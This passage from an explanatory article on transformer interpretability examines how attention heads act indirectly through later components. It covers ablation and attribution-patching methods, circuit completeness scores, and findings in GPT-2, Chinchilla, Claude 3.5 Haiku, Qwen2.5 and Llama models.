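Measuring the direct effect with mean or resample ablation should avoid this error, because head 0.2's output and its replacement have nearly equal attributions. Janiak and colleagues recommend activation patching for a similar reason. They also recommend testing prompts that have different correct answers.

Erasure could lead a researcher to overlook an indirect head. Janiak and colleagues describe erasure as a way to free space in the residual stream, where a head writes something, later components use it, and other heads then clear it away. Anyone who searched for indirect heads by selecting those with near-zero attributions would exclude head 0.2, even if its real function were to supply the components between it and the erasing heads. The study didn't identify any such components, and it covers only one head in one small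 model.

Erasure and self-repair can both give a head a large direct effect and a small total effect. McGrath and colleagues separate them with a toy model whose output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is an early component's contribution, normally equal to the input $u$, and $f$ is the later response. Under erasure, $f = -x$, so the output is zero with or without the early component. Under self-repair, $f$ is zero in the intact model and becomes $u$ if we delete $x$, so the output is always $u$. We can tell them apart by looking at the later components in the intact run. If they already oppose the head, its contribution never fully reaches the answer. If they respond only after the ablation, the head does contribute to the answer in the intact run, but the ablation hides this.

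### Estimates from gradients

Testing every component by ablation is expensive, so researchers often estimate the results from gradients. Attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient of the outcome:

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n' - n\big)^{T}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}.$$

Here $n$ is the component's output on the prompt, $n'$ its output on another prompt, and $\mathcal{L}$ the outcome, such as the loss. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component at once. But the estimate assumes that the outcome changes linearly, so it fails when a softmax is saturated, meaning that one position already has almost all the attention. Elhage and colleagues noted the same weakness for previous-token heads.

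Suppose the correct position in our ten-position example has a score of 10 rather than 4. The induction head's attention to it is then 0.9996, and the head adds 5.00 to the right logit. If we remove the match, that attention falls to 0.1 and the logit drops by 4.50. Attribution patching gives an estimated drop of only $5 \times 0.0004 \times 10 = 0.02$, because the gradient of the attention with respect to the score is 0.0004.

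Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found many errors of this kind among keys and queries in Pythia-12B. Their correction recomputes the softmax with the changed key or query and uses the gradient only from that point on. In the example, this gives the correct answer, 4.50, because the logit is proportional to the attention weight. Correcting all the keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes. On a prompt about countries and cities, the correction removed most of the serious underestimates for attention components.

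The correction helps identify which keys and queries matter, but it may not identify the earlier heads that shaped them, because the estimate for an earlier head still uses a gradient that has passed through the saturated softmax. After finding an important key, a researcher still has to trace its source with path patching.

Gradient estimates can also mislead when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises a logit by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 2.2 through later components, for a total effect of −0.2. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −2.0, an error of only 9%, the estimated total is zero. Kramár and colleagues address this by repeating the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, then averaging the absolute values. When the blocked layer carries some of the indirect effect, the two effects no longer cancel.

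In Pythia-12B, the correction greatly improved the estimates for three MLP neurons that the original method had badly underestimated. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected under cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused the underestimate, it must have been a different kind. The problem depended heavily on the prompt, and averaging over many prompts made the correction less useful.

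Neither correction addresses redundancy, because both try to predict what happens when we change one component alone. Edin and colleagues show that redundancy between positions also makes gradients small. If $a_j$ is the attention score of position $j$, $s_j$ its attention weight, and $g_j$ the effect of that weight on an output logit $z$, then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

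When two positions contribute equally, the term for that pair is zero. If the two also receive nearly all the attention, the other terms in the sum are small, so the gradient is close to zero even though the logit depends on the two positions together.

They approximate the joint effect by flattening the softmax during the backward pass, which brings positions with different contributions into the sum. Their full method also holds the normalisation fixed and corrects for double counting when an earlier output affects both factors of a product. It averaged 2.13 across models and tasks on *MIB*'s measure of how much performance the selected connections preserve, compared with 1.56 for the next-best method tested on all of them. It did about as well as existing methods on a second measure, which ignores whether a connection helps or hurts.

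The higher score only weakly supports the softmax correction. The researchers tested each part of their method on a related problem, scoring the importance of input tokens. On yes-or-no questions, removing the correction changed one of their two main scores by at most 0.06 in any of five models, while removing one of the other two parts lowered it by up to 0.50. They also acknowledge that the correction assumes a change affects all the redundant positions together, which isn't always true.

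Gradient methods are most useful for choosing which heads to test. An ablation will expose a false alarm, but a head that the estimate misses may never be tested. To limit this risk, Kramár and colleagues replace the outputs of random subsets of the low-scoring components. The results give a statistical upper limit on how large an effect the estimate could have missed.

### What a circuit's score leaves open

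A circuit can perform well in isolation and still omit important routes. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who finds only one will see it match the model's performance. If the researcher then removes that circuit, the model still succeeds because the other circuit remains.

They therefore asked whether their circuit continues to match the full model after further damage. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ a set of heads to remove from both. The incompleteness score is

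$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|.$$

The score was small for each of ten random sets of heads, and also for whole classes of heads. But choosing heads one at a time to maximize the score raised it to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret most of the worst sets. The missing parts might be routes that the intact model uses or backups that matter only after an ablation, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Given this score, we shouldn't assume that the known heads are the only ones that feed the S-inhibition heads or the name movers, but it doesn't undermine the evidence for the individual connections that path patching found.

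The circuit's score also depends on how researchers calculate it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They tested the names circuit by ablating the connections outside it instead of whole heads, and only at the specified token positions. The circuit's median score was then well over 100%. This test best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit. A score above 100% means the omitted connections, taken together, normally reduce the model's preference for the right name.

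A circuit's score can even depend on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. If we average first, both have a mean of 2.5 and the circuit scores 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

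Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and some outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit scored higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still behave quite differently from the model on some prompts, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case too.

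### Combining the checks

Suppose we suspect that an early head acts through the queries of a later head. No single measurement would settle this, but the following tests together would make a strong case:

1. **Measure the direct effect with mean and resample ablation,** on prompts with different correct answers. It should be small each time. This guards against the error that direct logit attribution makes with head 0.2 in GELU-4L.
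2. **Measure the total effect with the same replacements** and the final normalisation held fixed. If the effect appears only under zero ablation, the later components may simply need a constant. If it is small, we should ablate similar heads together before ruling the head out.
3. **Path-patch into the later head's queries, keys and values separately.** Only the queries should matter, and the later head's attention should move in the predicted direction.
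4. **Ablate the early head again while holding the later head's queries at their intact values.** Most of the damage should disappear. If it doesn't, the early head also acts through other components, and we can repeat the test with more of them held fixed.
5. **Replace the early head's output with its output on a prompt that calls for the opposite answer.** The model's preference should move towards that answer, as it did when Wang and colleagues reversed the S-inhibition heads' signals.

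The fourth test measures how much of the effect depends on the proposed route, which path patching into the queries doesn't show. The fifth test's result is the hardest to produce through general damage. For a redundant head, we may have to run both tests on the whole group of redundant heads, since changing one may have little effect.

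## Do such heads appear in other tasks and in larger models?

Heads that act through later components also appear outside GPT-2 small, in models with up to 70 billion parameters and on tasks that range from naming colours to answering exam questions. The evidence for each connection varies a lot:

| Model | Earlier component | Later component | Route | Test of the connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
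| GPT-2 medium (345M parameters) | Inhibition heads | Mover heads | Queries | Path patching |
| GPT-2 medium | Content gatherer heads | Mover heads | Queries | Path patching |
| Chinchilla (70B) | Content gatherer heads | Heads that choose an answer letter | Queries | Path patching |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (size undisclosed) | Heads that record the previous word | Induction heads | Keys | Changing features in the keys |
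| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | A context-matching head | An induction head | Queries or keys | Ablation |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Induction heads | Neurons in late MLPs | MLP input | None; inferred from ablations |

None of these is a current frontier model. GPT-2 medium dates from 2019, Chinchilla from 2022 and the other three from 2024. The results show that models other than GPT-2 small also have indirect heads, but they don't show how much the largest models of 2026 rely on them.

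### The names circuit in GPT-2 medium

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the search for the names circuit in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads in 24 layers. They found every class of head that Wang and colleagues had described. Three inhibition heads, 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 (also printed as 13.14 in the paper), affect the queries of the heads that copy the name. Induction and duplicate-token heads supply the inhibition heads' values.

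The main difference from GPT-2 small is negative mover head 19.1. The negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right name, but head 19.1 attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model predict the right name. Head 19.1 also has the largest direct effect of any head on this task.

Merullo and colleagues then gave the model a different task, Colored Objects. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the pencil's colour. A solved example comes first and shows the model that it should answer with a colour.

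The mover heads that copy the colour are mostly the same, but different heads direct them. Path patching into the movers' queries identified heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, which attend from the last token to the object in the question and to the word "color". The researchers call these heads content gatherers. They steer the movers towards the right answer, whereas inhibition heads steer them away from a wrong one.

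When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what the model would get by picking one of the three colours at random. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%. Blocking attention to only the object also lowered accuracy to about chance, while blocking attention to "color" did not reduce it. The movers therefore seem to depend on the content gatherers for the identity of the object.

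The content gatherers get much of their information through their values at the second "pencil", where duplicate-token heads such as 6.4 and induction heads such as 9.3 write their output. The chain on this task therefore works by the same two routes as the names circuit, first through values, then through queries.

If each circuit includes the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching, the two circuits share 25 heads. Four heads belong only to the names circuit (the three inhibition heads and 19.1) and three only to the colours circuit (the content gatherers), so the overlap is 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. The figure depends on the threshold, which the researchers set just high enough to include the heads they had identified on both tasks.

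Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap much. The researchers also traced a task in which the model completes a span of years, for example by following "1732 to 17" with a number above 32. The circuit for this task relies mainly on MLPs, and only four of its 18 components also belong to the colours circuit and three to the names circuit.

### Switching inhibition heads on

GPT-2 medium always answers the colour question with one of the three listed colours, but it picks the right one only half the time. Its inhibition heads are active on this task but attend to right and wrong colours alike. Replacing their contribution to the movers' queries improved the logit difference by 1–3%.

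If these heads can steer the movers on any task, giving them the right target should fix many of the errors. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, and did the same to head 19.1 in some runs:

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover 19.1 | 78.1% |
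| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

Because head 19.1 acts directly on the logits, 81.5% is the better measure of what the inhibition heads can do. With all four heads changed, the model made no new mistakes.

The mover heads also changed as expected from the names circuit. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Head 19.1 can't have caused the change in attention, because none of the main mover heads is in a later layer.

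General damage is unlikely to explain a gain of 32 percentage points. But the researchers needed the right answer to choose where to point the heads, so the repair doesn't show that the model could have solved these questions by itself. Head 12.3 also directly lowers the logits of the colours it attends to. The researchers judged this effect too small to explain the gain, but it may account for some of the 32 points. Holding the movers' queries at their original values during the repair would show how much of the gain comes from this direct effect.

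Merullo and colleagues speculate that the order of the model's layers prevents it from doing this unaided. The content gatherers are mostly in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, so information about the object in question may not be ready when the inhibition heads run. A deeper model would have room for more inhibition heads after the content gatherers.

### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla 70B

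The largest model in the table is Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on many subjects. The model must output the letter of the right option, from A to D. Smaller models in the same family fail at this. With five solved examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about chance, compared with 68% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

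Lieberum and colleagues ranked all heads and MLPs by direct effect. The top 45 components accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. Some of these were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the correct letter and copy it. The researchers then measured the total effects of the same 45. One head, L24 H18, had a small direct effect but a very large total effect.

L24 H18 attends from the last token to the end of the right answer's text. The researchers call it and two heads with a similar pattern, L19 H51 and L26 H20, content gatherers. Path patching from L24 H18 into the queries of the correct letter heads consistently increased those heads' attention to the right letter.

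A correct letter head would struggle to find the right option without help from earlier heads. Each letter comes before the text of its option, and tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the key at "B" contains no information about whether the text of option B is right. The model could sometimes find the answer by elimination, for example if it has already ruled out A, B and C when it reaches "D". But usually, information about which option is right has to reach the head through the query at the last token.

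To check this, Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into its average, $\bar q$ or $\bar k$, and a deviation from it, $\Delta q$ or $\Delta k$. The match between them is then

$$q^T k = (\bar q + \Delta q)^T\, \bar k \;+\; \bar q^T \Delta k \;+\; \Delta q^T \Delta k.$$

The first term is the same for all four letters. The second could favour one letter, but in practice only the third contained much information about which letter was correct.

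They could compress the deviations to three dimensions without hurting the heads' performance on ordinary questions. In this space, the keys for the four letters form the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points roughly towards the corner for the right answer. The signal from the content gatherers must help set this direction. With random letters as labels, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so the signal seems partly to represent a place in the list and partly to be specific to the letters A to D.

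The researchers call their work on the content gatherers preliminary. They showed that L24 H18 affects the correct letter heads' attention, but not how much of its total effect comes from doing so. Because they ranked components by direct effect first, they would have missed any head with a large total effect but no direct effect. The total effects were also erratic. Almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect when the right answer was B, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

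### Explaining attention scores with features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic has since developed a method for finding which information makes a head attend to a particular position. Its earlier "attribution graphs" traced how features influence one another and the output, but they kept the attention patterns fixed. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku processed a text about a visit to Aunt Sally and reached the word "Aunt" again, the graph showed information about "Sally" flowing from its first mention to the prediction. It couldn't show why the model had attended to "Sally", so it would miss a head's influence on where later heads attend.

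Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by using sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream as a sum of features. If feature $f$ has strength $a_f$ and direction $v_f$ at the attending position, and $g$ is a feature at the attended position, the attention score is approximately

$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_{f,g} a_f\, a_g\; v_f^T W_{QK}\, v_g.$$

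Each term in the sum pairs one feature in the query with one in the key, so a researcher can rank the terms by size to see which features the head is matching. The full score also includes bias terms and anything the features don't capture.

In the Aunt Sally example, heads that move information from "Aunt" to "Sally" write a feature at "Sally" indicating that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction heads attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. This is K-composition, as in the two-layer models, but it matches meanings as well as exact tokens.

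The heads that record "Aunt" are also more selective than the standard previous-token head. Their attention scores depend mainly on a first name at the attending position and a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the attended position. Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of this analysis, so position may matter too.

To test the keys, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only when computing the relevant heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the route through the keys matters, but it doesn't test the earlier heads themselves, because the researchers changed the features rather than the heads that wrote them.

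They had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a position, a later head starts attending to it. This would be a form of self-repair in attention patterns, which studies that measure only direct effects can't detect.

Kamath and colleagues also studied a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. Some heads attend to the text of the right answer because an earlier computation has marked it with a "correct answer" feature. The model can already determine whether an option is right at its text, but not at its letter. The researchers confirmed the feature's role by weakening it at the right option and adding it at a wrong one, which changed the model's answer. This may explain how the content gatherers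 in the Chinchilla study find the right text, which that study left open, although the two models may not work the same way.

The method explains attention scores but not attention weights. A position can receive little attention because another position scores higher, and a researcher still has to look for such competition by hand.

### An earlier head behind a puzzling attention pattern

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where an earlier head seems to explain attention that makes no sense from the tokens alone. A head in Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to attend from one thing to another that doesn't belong with it. In 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, one of them wrongly, the head attended most from the country to the foreign city 98% of the time.

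In a text about a trip to Zambia, this head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the unrelated word "a", with a weight of 0.87. The attention score depended most on an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and its OV circuit wrote the Zambian features that the later head read.

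When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell to 0.08. Across the other 51 African countries they tried, the median weight was 0.27. These results support the account of what the later head matches, but the replacements change the query, not the earlier head's output at "a". Ablating the earlier head at "a" and checking whether the attention disappears would test the connection between the two heads.

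*HeadVis* also gives a reason for caution about names like "inhibition head" and "content gatherer". An earlier study had identified one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads as measuring the width of a line of text. On a wider range of text, that head also links the two tokens of years such as 1776 and joins the fragments of long words. Another head, which selects answers in multiple-choice questions, also copies many other kinds of relevant content, and none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. An indirect role on one task may therefore be a small part of what a head does.

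### Heads that help induction heads choose the right context

An induction head can't reliably predict the next token by matching only the current one if that token has been followed by different tokens earlier in the text. Suppose a text consists of the sequences "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", repeated in random order. After "c", the next token might be "a" or "b", depending on which sequence is under way, so the head also needs information about what came before "c".

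Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on random tokens arranged in this way. As the text went on, some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to successors from the right sequence, while those in earlier layers attended to all possible successors. The same difference appeared in ordinary sentences. In a text that mentioned both San Antonio and San Francisco and pointed to the first, a late induction head attended more to "Antonio", while an early one attended to both about equally.

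To find out what the late induction heads depend on, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell whether the current sequence was the same as the one just before it. They called heads whose outputs allowed high accuracy "context-matching heads".

One of them, head 13.4 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, always attends to the previous token. After the researchers ablated it, induction head 14.3 in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the ones from the right sequence. Other previous-token heads probably still supplied the basic match, just as other heads can stand in for 4.11 in GPT-2 small.

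A head that attends one token back can supply a longer context through V-composition with earlier heads that also attend one token back. Another context-matching head, 14.8, attends to several preceding tokens itself.

The researchers didn't use path patching, but the model's layout limits the possible routes from 13.4 to 14.3. The two heads are in adjacent layers, so no other head can come between them. The effect must reach 14.3 either directly or through the MLP in layer 13, and it must enter through the queries or keys because it changes where 14.3 attends.

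Saanum and colleagues also ablated all heads with a classifier accuracy above 85%. This made the models' predictions and the induction heads' choice of context much worse. Ablating an equal number of randomly chosen heads that didn't encode the context did much less damage. They report similar results in four other models, the largest of which have about 3 billion parameters.

These experiments used zero ablation, so some of the damage may come from removing the heads' average output. They also didn't measure the context-matching heads' direct effects. The experiments are therefore better evidence that these heads help induction heads attend correctly than that they do nothing else.

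### Do induction heads feed repetition neurons?

A head's output can also act through an MLP. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) proposes that induction heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate "repetition neurons", MLP neurons that become more active when a model starts repeating itself.

In the main experiments, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B sort short sequences into two classes, with ten solved examples in each prompt. In one task, "X H X H" belongs to the class with a pattern and "Z E W F" to the other. They ablated the 3% of heads with the highest induction scores, 250 repetition neurons from the last fifth of the layers, or both, and measured how often the model still recognised sequences with a pattern.

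Across five tasks, removing the heads lowered this rate by 53–77 percentage points, and removing the neurons lowered it by 38–68. Removing both lowered it by more than 90 points on three of the tasks. Removing random heads and neurons together had almost no effect. From these results, Doan and colleagues infer a cascade from the heads to the neurons.

In a strict cascade, the neurons would get all their information about patterns from these heads, and the heads would affect the answer only through these neurons. Removing the heads alone would then do as much damage as removing both groups. Removing both did more damage, which suggests that the two groups contribute partly independently. A cascade could still exist if the remaining heads continued to pass information to the neurons, but two groups working in parallel would also fit the results.

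Another problem is that the model had only two labels to choose from, so part of the loss may reflect a shift towards one of them. Without the heads, it recognised fewer patterned sequences but classified more unpatterned ones correctly. On the repetition task, accuracy fell by 77 points on patterned sequences and rose by 15 on unpatterned ones.

A more direct test would be to remove the induction heads, check whether the repetition neurons become less active, and then restore only those neurons' normal activity to see whether the answers recover. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that changes in performance alone can't establish what the neurons do.

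### Induction heads and function vectors

The broadest claim about induction heads is that they let models learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. But function-vector heads may matter more for this kind of learning. They write a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite".

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) looked for these heads by shuffling the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average on correct prompts for that task and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They studied 12 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, all released by 2023.

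Few heads rank in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors. Seven of the 12 models had no such heads, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But function-vector heads tend to have higher induction scores than most heads, so removing the top induction heads also removes some that carry function vectors. So when Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of one kind, they kept any that ranked in the top 2% for the other.

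In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. These are total effects, because later layers could respond in both cases. The remaining induction heads therefore contribute little to these tasks, either directly or through other heads, unless redundancy or self-repair hides their contribution.

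This seems to conflict with the large losses in Llama-3.1-8B. But Doan and colleagues also removed induction heads that carry function vectors, and their tasks depend on spotting repetition, which suits induction heads. The result also depends on the measure. Olsson and colleagues used how much better a model predicts late in a text than early on, and by that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in most of the larger models.

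Function-vector heads probably also act indirectly. Yin and Steinhardt added up the average outputs of the top function-vector heads for a task and inserted the sum a third of the way through the model, on prompts with shuffled examples. In most models, this restored most of the lost accuracy. The inserted vector is the same for every question, so its direct contribution would favour the same words whether the question was "hot" or "big". Later components must combine it with the question to produce "cold" for "hot" and "small" for "big". A successor head's output, by contrast, depends on the current item and can directly make the right answer more likely.

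Yin and Steinhardt also suggest that induction heads are a step towards function-vector heads, but during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which then declined. No head changed in the opposite direction.

This pattern doesn't show that induction heads feed function-vector heads when a trained model processes a prompt. Function-vector heads tend to be in slightly later layers, so they could receive input from induction heads, and path patching could test whether they do. Testing the claim about training would require a different experiment, such as suppressing induction heads as a model learns and seeing whether function-vector heads still form.
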